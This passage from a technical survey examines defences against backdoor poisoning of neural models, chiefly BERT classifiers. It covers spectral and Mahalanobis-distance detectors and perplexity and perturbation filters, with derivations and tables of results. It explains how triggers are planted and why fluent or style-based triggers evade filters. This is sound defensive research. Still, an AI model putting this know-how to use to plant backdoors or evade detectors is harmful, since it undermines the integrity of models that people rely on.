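|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.0σ | 14.1σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ | 31.6σ |

These gaps are large because the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. At 5% poisoning, a gap of 10.95σ guarantees that the means are at least 9.95σ apart along v. At most 5% of a group lies more than 4.47 standard deviations from its mean, by Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. The overall mean lies 5% of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned one. All but 5% of clean samples are therefore within 0.50σ + 4.47σ = 4.97σ of the overall mean, and all but 5% of poisoned samples are at least 9.45σ − 4.47σ = 4.98σ from it.

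Tran and colleagues state the lemma for every poisoning rate below 50%, but their proof leaves out the offset between the overall mean and the clean mean. With the offset included, their argument works with a constant of 6 only up to a rate of about 5%. At 10%, it needs a constant of about 7.4.

The guarantee is also fairly weak. In a class of 4,750 clean and 250 poisoned images, it allows 237 clean images above the threshold and 12 poisoned ones below it. If those 237 clean images had the highest scores, removing the 375 highest-scoring images would remove only 138 of the poisoned ones.

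In practice the method worked well even with smaller gaps than the lemma requires. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and added 500 poisoned images to one class. The poison moved the class mean by 6.19 for planes labelled as birds and by 7.34 for cars labelled as cats. Since one image in eleven was poisoned, the gaps between the clean and poisoned means were eleven times as large, about 68 and 81. The singular values they report imply clean standard deviations of at most 16.9 and 14.4 in any direction. The gaps were therefore about 4.0σ and 5.6σ, while the lemma requires at least 8.1σ at this poisoning rate. Yet in their experiments with this network and 500 poisoned images, the method never left more than 7 poisoned images in the training set. With 250 poisoned images it left as many as 57, but even then the retrained model assigned only 2.00% of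 triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.20% for a model trained on clean data.

Clean and poisoned images overlapped on simpler scores of the same features, such as the length of the feature vector or its projection onto a random direction. Spectral Signatures also failed to separate them when applied to raw pixels, which supports the idea that the model amplifies the trigger.

This evaluation assumed that the target class was known, which *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) identifies as a practical difficulty. A developer who does not know the target class and allows for 250 poisoned images has to remove 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 7.5% of the data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for instance, still uses the method, applying it to models of source code.

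### Finding weaker signals with SPECTRE

The direction of greatest variance may not separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Suppose clean features have a variance of 100 along direction A and 1 along direction B, and 5% of the samples are shifted by 6 along B. The variance along B rises to only 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.7, so the direction of greatest variance is still A, along which poisoned and clean samples look the same. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the signal in image features commonly lies in such low-variance directions, and that Spectral Signatures failed under most of the attacks they tried.

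Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the features so that clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variances along A and B become 1 and 2.7, which makes B the top direction. DAN's Mahalanobis distance involves the same rescaling, but DAN's user can estimate the clean covariance from trusted texts. A developer without clean samples has only the contaminated training set. Whitening with the covariance of that whole set makes the variance 1 in every direction, including B, so B no longer stands out.

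SPECTRE therefore uses robust covariance estimation, which tries to recover the mean and covariance that the data would have without the outliers. For Gaussian clean data, the estimator it uses has a relative error of the order of ε log(1/ε), wherever the attacker places the poisoned samples. However, the number of samples it needs grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 features, the 5,000 clean images per class that Hayase and colleagues had were far too few.

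SPECTRE first reduces the features to the k directions with the greatest variance. If k is too small, this may discard the separating direction. If k is too large, the data include directions in which clean features have many extreme values, which distort the estimator's results. SPECTRE therefore tries a range of values and keeps the one that produces the highest average outlier score. Even for k = 50 and ε = 5%, k²/ε² is a million, so the guarantee for the estimator motivates the method but probably does not cover the experiments. Robust estimation still helped in those experiments. In one attack with 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 249, compared with 203 with ordinary whitening and 131 with no whitening.

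After whitening, SPECTRE needs a score for each sample. It adapts one from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). Let gᵢ be the whitened features of sample i, C the covariance of all the whitened features, and ‖C‖ its largest eigenvalue. Then

τᵢ = gᵢᵀQgᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1))

With α = 0, Q is the identity matrix and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by k. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the directions with the most remaining variance, and in the limit only on the top one. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of a direction with a variance of 1.

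Wang and colleagues later proved the first guarantee for this kind of filter. They assume that clean and poisoned features are both Gaussian and that the poisoned ones vary less than the clean ones in every direction, with a variance ratio of at most ξ < 1. The filter then succeeds if

√(ΔᵀΣ_D⁻¹Δ) ≥ c√(log(1/ε) + ξ)

The left side is the Mahalanobis distance between the two means. It compares the gap with clean variation in the direction of the gap, whereas Tran and colleagues' lemma uses the largest variation in any direction. The required gap also grows more slowly as poisoning becomes rarer. As ε falls from 5% to 1%, √(1/ε) grows by a factor of 2.2 and √log(1/ε) by a factor of 1.2. For a suitable c, the filter can reduce the poisoned share from ε to the order of ε³. But Wang and colleagues do not give a value for c, so their theorem does not give the required gap in standard deviations.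 The number of samples also has to grow with d²/ε³.

### What a distance can and cannot detect

DAN ignores the direction in which a text deviates from clean data. A calculation under an idealised model shows what this costs. Assume that clean features are Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, and that a trigger shifts them without changing their spread. After whitening, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean sample in d dimensions is

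z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

where the z's are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). With BERT's 768 features, these are 768 and about 39.

If the trigger shifts a sample by 5 standard deviations in one direction, it adds 5² = 25 to the expected squared distance, well within that distance's normal variation of 39. But if the direction is known, a detector can project the sample onto it, where clean samples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and poisoned ones have mean 5.

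| Score | Clean mean and standard deviation | Poisoned mean and standard deviation | FAR at an FRR of 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 768 and 39 | 793 and 40 | 84% | 67% |
| Projection onto the known direction | 0 and 1 | 5 and 1 | 0.04% | 99.98% |

Under the Gaussian model, a trigger must shift the features by about 12 standard deviations for the distance to reach an AUROC of 99%. All six attacks on BERT exceeded 99% at some layer, which implies shifts of at least that size if the model holds. Real features are not Gaussian, so the figure is only a rough guide.

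A distance does have the advantage of responding to the total shift, however many directions the shift is spread over. If a trigger moves every one of the 768 features by half a standard deviation, the squared distance rises by 192, almost five times its normal variation. A distance also responds when poisoned features are only more variable than clean ones. If their variance is 20% higher in every direction and their mean is unchanged, the squared distance rises by 154, although no single projection would reveal much. But a distance misses poisoned samples that lie unusually close to the clean mean. Many samples with an inserted sentence did so at BERT's early layers.

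Yang and colleagues give the statistical argument for using a direction when one is available. Suppose clean samples follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and identity covariance, and poisoned ones the same Gaussian shifted by a vector u. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at a point r is

−½‖r − u‖² + ½‖r‖² = uᵀr − ½‖u‖²

The density ratio depends on r only through its projection onto u, so under this model no other score can have a lower FAR than that projection at the same FRR. If the direction of u is unknown and all directions are equally likely, the density ratio averaged over them depends only on the length of r, so distance is the best score available. DAN's user is in roughly this position because they have no poisoned samples and judge each text alone.

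A developer with the whole training set can estimate the direction of the shift from the data if enough of it is poisoned. A standard result for large random matrices is that the top direction of n whitened samples with d features starts to align with a shift of s standard deviations once ε(1 − ε)s² exceeds √(d/n), where ε is the fraction of samples poisoned. With 768 features and 5,000 samples, this threshold is 0.39. For a shift of 5 at 5% poisoning, ε(1 − ε)s² is 1.19, and the estimated direction should be close enough to the true one to preserve a shift of about 4.4. At 1% poisoning it is 0.25, and the top direction would be mostly noise.

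Relying on a single direction can also fail if the poison spans several directions. Hayase and colleagues compared both kinds of score after robust whitening. They tested a trigger that changes one pixel and a variant that changes a different pixel in each group of poisoned images.

| Poisoned images | Different pixels | Left by squared distance | Left by top direction | Left by SPECTRE's score |
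|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3 | 118 | 0 |
| 250 | 2 | 69 | 97 | 30 |
| 62 | 3 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

They attribute the pattern to the signal's strength. A strong signal occupies several directions, so the top direction misses part of it, while a weak signal occupies few and barely affects the distance. One pixel in 500 images gave a signal with several directions, and three pixels in 62 images gave one with few. This is perhaps surprising, but the comparison changes both the number of pixels and the number of images, so it cannot separate their effects.

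### Backdoors and natural features

These results do not distinguish an attack from an ordinary feature of the data. Tran and colleagues' lemma applies to any small group with a sufficiently different mean. If 5% of the images in a class showed an unusual but genuine variety of the object, they could meet the same condition, and the developer would then discard them.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this problem is unavoidable. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify pictures of other things as cats if they contained a hat. This is a backdoor by the usual definition, but a dataset could also contain many cats in hats without any attacker. If an attacker's dataset were identical to one collected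 without an attacker, a detector that receives only the data would return the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which antlers made a CIFAR-10 model more likely to predict "deer".

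They conclude that every defence has to make assumptions about the clean data or the attack. Latent separability is one such assumption. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, that poisoned samples do not help the model on clean ones, or that the useful natural features all appear in more samples than the attacker can poison. The argument does not imply that any of these assumptions is usually false, and it does not establish how often separation occurs in practice.

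A clean reference set supplies some of the missing information, since a developer can check whether hats are as common in trusted pictures of cats as in the suspect ones. But the developer must instead assume that the reference set represents normal data. If a DAN user's reference set lacks some legitimate kind of text, DAN may wrongly flag all text of that kind. Tran and colleagues tested a related case by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and poisoning it. Their method still removed every poisoned image. However, cats and dogs were equally common, so the experiment does not show what happens to a rare natural group.

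Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define g(k) as the average output of models on samples with a given feature when exactly k training samples have that feature. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more such sample. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better backdoor, so there would be no reason to design a detector to flag the planted one instead. This argument is reasonable if the goal is to remove every feature that could be exploited, but less convincing if the goal is to find tampering, because an attacker only needs a trigger that works and may well choose one weaker than the strongest natural feature.

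### Models without clear separation

Yu and colleagues give recent evidence that poisoned samples do not always separate. They plotted the last-layer features of several backdoored CIFAR-10 models with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The poisoned images formed a separate group in five of the plots but not in three others. The same attack could produce a separate group in one network but not in another. The Blended attack did so in a ResNet-18 but not in a GoogLeNet, and Bpp, which reduces the range of colours in an image, did so in a PreAct ResNet-18 but not in an EfficientNet.

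A model can satisfy their inequality with a small δ if it adjusts the target class's weights in the direction of δ or raises the class's constant. In the example with two features, if the model gives the second feature a weight of 4, the trigger has to add only 1 to that feature, and the poisoned review lands at (−2, 1), close to the clean negative reviews. A detector that compares the review with the nearest class mean, as DAN does, might then miss it, but a comparison with clean positive reviews would still reveal it.

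The plots are weaker evidence against feature-level detection in general. They show only the last layer, where separation also dropped for most of the attacks on BERT. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a separation that exists in the full feature space. Hayase and colleagues found poisoned and clean images completely mixed in the two directions of greatest variance but clearly separated in two others. Yang and colleagues found something similar with BAAT, an attack that uses meaningful attributes of an image as its trigger. The raw features of the two groups overlapped in their plot, but the groups separated after the researchers subtracted from each image the part that a combination of clean images of the same class could reproduce.

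## Experiments comparing the score with input-level filters

Even if poisoned texts lie far from clean ones in BERT's hidden layers, a user might prefer a defence that does not need to read those layers. Chen and colleagues compared DAN with three such defences. ONION is an input-level filter that looks for words that do not fit the text. STRIP and RAP are perturbation tests. STRIP replaces words in the text, RAP adds one, and both record how the model's output changes.

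### ONION

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, start from the observation that an inserted trigger usually makes a text less fluent. They measure fluency by perplexity, which depends on how well a language model can predict each word from the words before it. If the language model gives the n words of a text the probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, then

perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(−1/n)

A text in which every word has a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Less predictable words raise the perplexity.

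ONION processes each incoming text in four steps:

1. It computes the perplexity of the whole text with GPT-2, a language model from 2019.
2. It deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity of the remaining text.
3. It gives each word a suspicion score, the perplexity of the whole text minus the perplexity without that word.
4. It deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the text to the classifier.

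Suppose a text has four ordinary words with a probability of 1/10 each and the trigger "mn" with a probability of 1/100,000. Its perplexity is (10⁴ × 10⁵)^(1/5), or about 63. Deleting "mn" lowers the perplexity to 10, so "mn" has a score of 53. Deleting an ordinary word raises the perplexity to 100, so that word has a score of −37. (In reality "mn" would also make the words after it harder to predict.)

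In Qi and colleagues' test with a rare-word trigger on SST-2, ONION deleted the trigger from 76% of the poisoned sentences. The attack succeeded on 18% of the sentences that lost the trigger and on all of those that kept it. ONION also deleted at least one word from 29% of the clean sentences, but this lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Chen and colleagues turned ONION into a detector by using the change in perplexity as an anomaly score for the text. This may put ONION at a disadvantage. Deleting a harmless word has little effect, but rejecting every text in which ONION found a suspicious word would have produced a false rejection rate (FRR) of 29% in Qi and colleagues' test. Lowering the FRR to 5% requires a higher threshold, so the detector misses more triggers.

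### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests an image by superimposing other patterns on it and measuring how random the model's predictions become. If a trigger determines the prediction, altering the rest of the input should make little difference, whereas the prediction for a clean input should become uncertain. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to text and audio.

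In Chen and colleagues' version, the user

1. makes 20 copies of the text;
2. replaces a share of the words in each copy, chosen at random, with words from texts outside the target class;
3. runs the classifier on every copy and computes the entropy of its output, H = −∑ y log₂ y, where y runs over the class probabilities;
4. averages the entropy over the copies and flags the text if the average is low.

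Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two classes, probabilities of 99% and 1% give an entropy of 0.08 bits, and probabilities of 70% and 30% give 0.88 bits. The average entropy should therefore be close to 0.08 bits for a triggered text and closer to 0.88 bits for a clean one.

STRIP did well in its designers' tests. On text, Gao and colleagues report an average false acceptance rate (FAR) of 1.1% at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 3%. They tested it on older kinds of text classifiers, not on BERT.

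### RAP

In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) add a single word to the text. They argue that backdoor training makes a model unusually robust on triggered texts, because the model learns to give the target label regardless of the other words. As evidence, they put a trigger into texts made of random words, and a backdoored BERT gave 99.56% of them the target label.

To use RAP, the user picks a rare word such as "cf" and changes only its embedding. Let p(x) be the probability of the target class for text x, and Δ(x) = p(x) − p(x with "cf" in front) the fall in that probability. The user adjusts the embedding to minimise the average over clean texts of the target class of

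λ · max(0, c_low − Δ(x)) + max(0, Δ(x) − c_up)

The first term penalises a fall smaller than c_low, for example 0.1. The second penalises a fall larger than c_up, because a word that is too strong could also lower the model's confidence in triggered texts. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms and is normally 1. No other part of the model changes, so texts without "cf" get the same predictions as before.

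The user then classifies each incoming text twice, with and without "cf", and flags it if the probability hardly falls. For instance, the probability might fall from 0.97 to 0.80 for a clean positive review but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for a triggered one. Yang, Lin and colleagues also prove that a suitable word exists if very small changes to the input can greatly lower the model's confidence on clean texts. They consider this condition easy to meet because earlier research had found tiny perturbations that mislead a model on almost any input.

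### Results on BERT

Chen and colleagues attacked BERT in six ways on each of three datasets: SST-2, IMDB and a Twitter dataset for recognizing offensive tweets. The target label for the tweets was "non-offensive". SST-2 sentences average 19 words, tweets 17 and IMDB reviews 230. RIPPLES and layer-wise poisoning inserted two trigger words per text, and the other attacks inserted one word or one sentence. Every attack succeeded on at least 91% of triggered texts.

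The researchers chose each defence's threshold to give an FRR of 5% on clean validation texts. At this FRR, a detector that flagged texts at random would have an FAR of 95%. The table gives the FARs as percentages.

| Dataset and attack | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 97.99 | 17.43 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| SST-2, inserted sentence | 91.89 | 100.00 | 43.60 | 0.27 |
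| SST-2, RIPPLES | 19.63 | 45.94 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| SST-2, layer-wise poisoning | 100.00 | 41.34 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| SST-2, embedding poisoning | 99.63 | 16.23 | 5.58 | 0.00 |
| SST-2, DFEP | 55.23 | 16.23 | 2.74 | 0.00 |
| SST-2, average | 77.40 | 39.53 | 9.31 | 0.51 |
| IMDB, rare word | 10.82 | 12.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| IMDB, inserted sentence | 45.00 | 81.40 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| IMDB, RIPPLES | 0.00 | 6.80 | 35.58 | 11.22 |
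| IMDB, layer-wise poisoning | 100.00 | 22.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IMDB, embedding poisoning | 3.73 | 13.00 | 18.75 | 2.27 |
| IMDB, DFEP | 3.66 | 13.73 | 26.89 | 5.21 |
| IMDB, average | 27.20 | 25.09 | 13.62 | 3.12 |
| Twitter, rare word | 3.75 | 23.22 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Twitter, inserted sentence | 0.07 | 100.00 | 1.56 | 0.02 |
| Twitter, RIPPLES | 0.28 | 66.10 | 0.00 | 2.13 |
| Twitter, layer-wise poisoning | 100.00 | 85.21 | 58.95 | 2.56 |
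| Twitter, embedding poisoning | 66.11 | 65.80 | 42.69 | 30.09 |
| Twitter, DFEP | 48.89 | 65.80 | 8.20 | 21.39 |
| Twitter, average | 36.52 | 67.69 | 18.58 | 9.47 |

DAN has the lowest average FAR on all three datasets, and the lowest or joint lowest FAR in 13 of the 18 tests. RAP usually comes second. RAP's average on SST-2 is high mainly because of the inserted-sentence attack. Excluding that attack, RAP averages 2.45% and DAN 0.56%.

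DAN's test FRR averaged 6.00% on SST-2 and 6.21% on Twitter, compared with 4.93% and 4.98% for RAP. DAN therefore rejected slightly more clean texts than intended. Rejecting more texts also helps it catch poisoned ones, but this is unlikely to account for most of the differences in the table.

### Why the other defences miss poisoned texts

ONION almost always fails when the trigger is a sentence. On SST-2 the trigger was "I have watched it with my friends three weeks ago", in which every word fits. If ONION deletes "friends", the rest of the sentence becomes less fluent and the perplexity probably rises, so "friends" gets a negative score. ONION would have to delete the whole sentence at once to detect the trigger.

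Chen and colleagues give a similar reason for ONION's weaker results against RIPPLES and layer-wise poisoning. They say that if ONION deletes one trigger word, the other still disrupts the text, so the perplexity hardly changes. This explanation is less convincing. In the example with "mn", a second trigger word of the same probability would raise the perplexity from 63 to 215, so deleting one of the two would lower it by 152, compared with 53 for a single trigger. The probabilities may differ in a real language model; for instance, a second meaningless token may be more probable after the first. But on IMDB, ONION's FAR is lower for RIPPLES than for a single rare word, so two trigger words do not always make detection harder.

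On Twitter, ONION also has trouble with single-word triggers. Yang, Lin and colleagues had already found this in 2021, and explain that offensive tweets contain rare words of their own. ONION deletes these along with the trigger, and the classifier then labels the remaining text as non-offensive, which is what the attacker wanted. If ONION is used only as a detector, the rare words can give clean tweets high suspicion scores, so the threshold has to be higher and more triggers go undetected.

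STRIP has to replace enough words to make the model uncertain about clean texts without removing the trigger from poisoned ones. Yang, Lin and colleagues point out that its designers assumed several trigger words per text. If a text has only one trigger word and STRIP replaces 40% of the words, about 40% of the copies lose the trigger. Chen and colleagues attribute STRIP's poor results to this. But they replaced only 5% of the words, except when the trigger was an inserted sentence on IMDB, so a single trigger word would have survived in about 95% of the copies. On SST-2, 5% is about one word per sentence. Replacing one word seldom changes the prediction for a clean review, so clean and poisoned reviews probably both had low entropy.

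Tweets are just as short, yet STRIP's FAR was only 3.75% for a rare word on Twitter. The replacement words there came from offensive tweets, and a single insult may be enough to lower the model's confidence that a clean tweet is harmless. Neither explanation accounts for layer-wise poisoning, where STRIP missed every poisoned text on all three datasets. An FAR of 100% is worse than random flagging, so the poisoned texts must have had higher entropy than many clean ones, whereas STRIP relies on their entropy being lower.

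RAP depends on how strongly the trigger controls the output. Embedding poisoning and DFEP change only the trigger word's embedding, and Chen and colleagues argue that this makes the backdoor weaker. The trigger still produces the target label, but adding "cf" lowers the model's confidence about as much as it does for a clean text. Their explanation fits RAP's results for these attacks on IMDB, but not its FAR of 58.95% for layer-wise poisoning on Twitter, because that attack trains the whole model.

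### Where DAN does worse

DAN's worst result on BERT is for embedding poisoning on Twitter, where it lets through 30.09% of the poisoned tweets. Against DFEP, it lets through 21.39%, while RAP lets through 8.20%. Tweets may contain so many unusual words, names and spellings that clean features are spread widely and a single odd word adds little to the distance. Chen and colleagues do not test this or offer another explanation. The covariance estimate is probably not the main cause, because DAN had far more reference texts for Twitter than for the other datasets.

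On IMDB, DAN lets through 11.22% of the reviews poisoned by RIPPLES, while ONION lets through 6.80% and STRIP catches them all. STRIP also beats DAN against DFEP on IMDB and RIPPLES on Twitter, and RAP beats DAN against the rare word, RIPPLES and DFEP attacks on Twitter. A user able to run two defences might therefore benefit from combining DAN with a perturbation test, but the combination would also raise the FRR unless the user set stricter thresholds.

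RAP's results also differ considerably from those in its own paper. The table below gives FARs for attacks on BERT that both groups tested.

| Dataset and attack | RAP in 2021, at an FRR of about 1% | RAP in 2022, at an FRR of about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, rare word | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| IMDB, inserted sentence | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| IMDB, embedding poisoning | 0.52 | 18.75 |
| Twitter, rare word | 0.00 | 0.07 |
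| Twitter, inserted sentence | 0.03 | 1.56 |
| Twitter, embedding poisoning | 0.18 | 42.69 |

A higher FRR makes detection easier, so the 2022 FARs should be lower, but the FAR for embedding poisoning on Twitter is more than 200 times as high. Unfamiliarity with RAP is unlikely to be the cause, since Wenkai Yang and Xu Sun co-wrote both papers. The result may depend on the trigger word, RAP's settings or how long the attacker trained the embedding. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the difference. This discrepancy makes DAN's advantage over RAP for embedding poisoning less certain than it appears in the table of results.

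### Fine-tuned models and other architectures

In a second set of experiments, the attacker poisons a model on IMDB or Yelp (another collection of reviews), and the user fine-tunes it on clean SST-2 data before deploying it. Chen and colleagues left out the rare-word attack because it does not survive fine-tuning. The other five attacks still succeeded on at least 98.9% of triggered texts.

Chen and colleagues also tested two attacks that target general pre-trained models and do not require the attacker to know the user's task. NeuBA trains the model to give any text with the trigger a fixed feature vector. BadPre trains it to predict wrong words whenever the trigger is present. After the user has fine-tuned the model, the attacker tries the planted triggers to find one that produces the desired label. Chen and colleagues then repeated the original attacks on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later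 models similar to BERT. On RoBERTa they used only four attacks, because embedding poisoning and DFEP did not succeed often enough.

| Setting | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned on IMDB, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 63.56 | 43.66 | 21.56 | 0.01 |
| Poisoned on Yelp, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 76.91 | 45.22 | 79.06 | 0.00 |
| NeuBA, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 100.00 | 16.22 | 93.11 | 0.00 |
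| BadPre, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 100.00 | 17.51 | 46.63 | 0.45 |
| NeuBA, fine-tuned on IMDB | 99.90 | 11.84 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa, four attacks | 43.01 | 52.71 | 23.49 | 1.13 |
| DeBERTa, six attacks | 89.79 | 36.37 | 25.45 | 9.68 |

The figures are again FARs in percent, averaged where a setting includes several attacks. Two averages differ from those Chen and colleagues published. For ONION after poisoning on Yelp, they give 56.53%, which is the sum of the five results divided by four instead of five. They therefore report DAN's lead over the next best defence in that setting as 56.5 percentage points, when it is 45. For DAN on DeBERTa, they give 9.84%, but the six results average 9.68%.

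Fine-tuning does not make DAN worse. Its FAR after fine-tuning is at most 0.05% for each of the ten combinations of attack and poisoned dataset. But RAP lets through 95% to 100% of the poisoned texts for four of the five attacks when Yelp is the poisoned dataset. Chen and colleagues explain that fine-tuning weakens the backdoor, so the word RAP adds lowers the model's confidence on poisoned texts as well as clean ones.

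The weakening may depend on the data used for fine-tuning. When Yang, Lin and colleagues poisoned a model on Yelp with RIPPLES and fine-tuned it on IMDB, RAP's FAR was only 0.62% at an FRR of about 1%. Against NeuBA, RAP also fails on SST-2 but works almost perfectly on IMDB. RAP may therefore still work after fine-tuning on long reviews but not on short sentences, although these experiments are too few to establish this.

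ONION's results barely change, because GPT-2 computes the perplexities without using the suspect model. For a single rare trigger in SST-2, ONION's FAR on BERT is between about 14% and 20%, whichever attack planted the backdoor and whether or not the user fine-tuned the model. This makes ONION more predictable than the perturbation tests.

As Chen and colleagues suggest, DAN's good results against NeuBA are to be expected, since NeuBA forces triggered texts to a chosen place in feature space. Their experiment shows that the abnormal features survive fine-tuning, but it provides little evidence about attacks that do not rely on them.

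In these comparisons, DAN does worst on DeBERTa, where it misses 44.92% of the texts poisoned with an inserted sentence. On RoBERTa it misses 4.18%, and on BERT at most 0.27%. The other defences do even worse on DeBERTa, with FARs between 76% and 99%. Chen and colleagues measured the separation at each layer only for BERT, so it is unclear whether sentence-poisoned texts fail to stand out at any of DeBERTa's layers or whether clean texts have unusually large distances at some of them. Either way, results on one architecture may not carry over to another.

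### Computing costs and access

| | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through a model per text | 20 | About one per word | 2 | 1 |
| Extra model | None | GPT-2 | None | None |
| Preparation | Set a threshold | Set a threshold | Train an embedding, set a threshold | Estimate means and covariances, set a threshold |
| Access to the suspect model | Output probabilities | None | Output probabilities, and weights that the user can edit | Hidden layers |

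DAN needs the least computation because it uses the single pass over the text that the classifier has to make anyway, and adds only the distance calculations. With two classes and twelve layers, the distances take about 14 million multiplications. A single BERT pass over a short review takes about two billion, because BERT's layers contain about 85 million weights and use each of them for every word or word fragment.

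ONION needs more computation for longer texts. Chen and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 about as large as BERT, so checking an average IMDB review with ONION takes roughly 230 times as much computation as classifying it once. STRIP needs 20 passes for a text of any length, but it can run them in parallel. RAP needs two passes per text, plus one-time training of the added word's embedding.

DAN needs little computation, but it requires access to the model's hidden layers, which many users do not have. A company that uses a closed model through an online service normally sends a text and receives only an answer. It cannot run DAN, and it cannot run RAP as designed, because RAP changes a word's embedding. It can still use ONION, which needs only the text, or STRIP if the service returns probabilities. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes two newer options for such users.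 BBCaL alters an input step by step and measures whether the predictions remain consistent, while Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts a language model to explain its answer and checks whether the explanation supports the answer.

All four defences in the comparison use clean validation texts, at least to set a threshold. DAN needs enough of them to estimate its covariance matrices, so a user with only a few dozen clean texts might prefer another defence even if they can read the hidden layers.

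### Perplexity filters against fluent triggers

Chen and colleagues' attacks all insert words or a sentence. More recent attacks often hide the trigger in the wording or style of the whole text, and work from 2025 and 2026 shows that perplexity filters handle these attacks poorly.

*TrapVLA* (2026) reports a test of ONION on 37 clean robot instructions and 148 that contained a fluent trigger phrase. ONION normally deletes a word if removing it lowers the perplexity. At that setting, it deleted part of the trigger in only 4 of the 148 instructions, and never the whole trigger. When it could also delete words whose removal raised the perplexity by less than 5, it deleted part of the trigger in 56.8% of the triggered instructions but also altered 94.6% of the clean ones, so there was no useful threshold.

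A trigger that consists only of style leaves a filter even less to delete. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the attacker rewrites texts in an emotional tone. ONION, set to a false positive rate of 5%, performed close to random guessing, and on TREC, a dataset of questions, the attack succeeded every time on every model. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) likewise describes stylebkd, an older style attack, as strongly resistant to ONION.

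*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) reports that several kinds of style-triggered text had lower perplexity than clean text, probably because a language model had rewritten them in a predictable way. A filter that scores whole texts and rejects those with high perplexity would therefore reject clean texts before these poisoned ones. Flagging unusually low perplexity instead would presumably also catch ordinary text that people had written with a language model's help.

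The researchers behind these three attacks have an interest in showing that their triggers evade detection, but papers on other subjects report similar weaknesses. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which proposes a defence for language models, notes that methods that delete single words cannot handle triggers of several words. *BadJudge* (2025) tested ONION on language models that grade other models' answers and found that it produced many false positives. The failures have the same cause as those in Chen and colleagues' experiments with inserted sentences. ONION can expose a trigger only if removing one word makes the text more fluent.

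Feature-level detectors can miss the same triggers as ONION. The emotional rewriting also defeated CUBE, a defence that clusters training samples by their features, because the rewritten texts overlapped with clean ones. Chen and colleagues did not test DAN on style or syntax triggers, and it scored lower in later re-runs on such attacks.

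## Later experiments that re-ran the score on other attacks and models

Two later papers tested DAN on syntax and style triggers and repeated the rare-word and inserted-sentence attacks. DAN did much worse in both papers, even against the kinds of trigger it had caught almost perfectly in 2022. Yi and colleagues, including the DAN paper's first author, used DAN as a baseline for BadActs. They reported an average AUROC of 86.09% for DAN over four datasets and four attacks, and only 70.42% for rare words on SST-2. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested DAN on three datasets and four models and reported an average AUROC of 84.05% and an average false acceptance rate (FAR) of 48.41%. Their FAR for rare words on BERT and SST-2 was 40.68%, compared with the 0.00% that Chen and colleagues had found.

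Each paper proposes a new score that did better than DAN on the same models. How these scores work helps narrow down what went wrong with DAN.

### Counting abnormal neurons

BadActs repairs suspicious inputs inside the model by moving abnormal activations back towards the range that clean texts produce. To decide which inputs need repair, Yi and colleagues use a score called NAS. A neuron here is a single number that the model computes in a hidden layer. The user records the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each neuron's activation aᵢ over clean texts. The score is then

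NAS(x) = the number of neurons i for which |aᵢ(x) − μᵢ| ≤ 3σᵢ

A text is more suspicious when fewer neurons have activations within three standard deviations of their mean. If activations were Gaussian, about 0.27% of neurons would fall outside that range on a clean text, or about 25 of the 9,216 in a model with twelve layers of 768 neurons. A trigger that moved 200 neurons by three standard deviations would push about half of them out of range, raising the number outside to about 125.

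NAS responds to different anomalies than DAN. A trigger that moved a single neuron, uncorrelated with the others, by 12 standard deviations would add 144 to the squared Mahalanobis distance but change NAS's count by only one. NAS also ignores correlations. If two neurons almost always rise and fall together, a text that raises one by two standard deviations and lowers the other by two is very unusual, yet both neurons are within their normal range.

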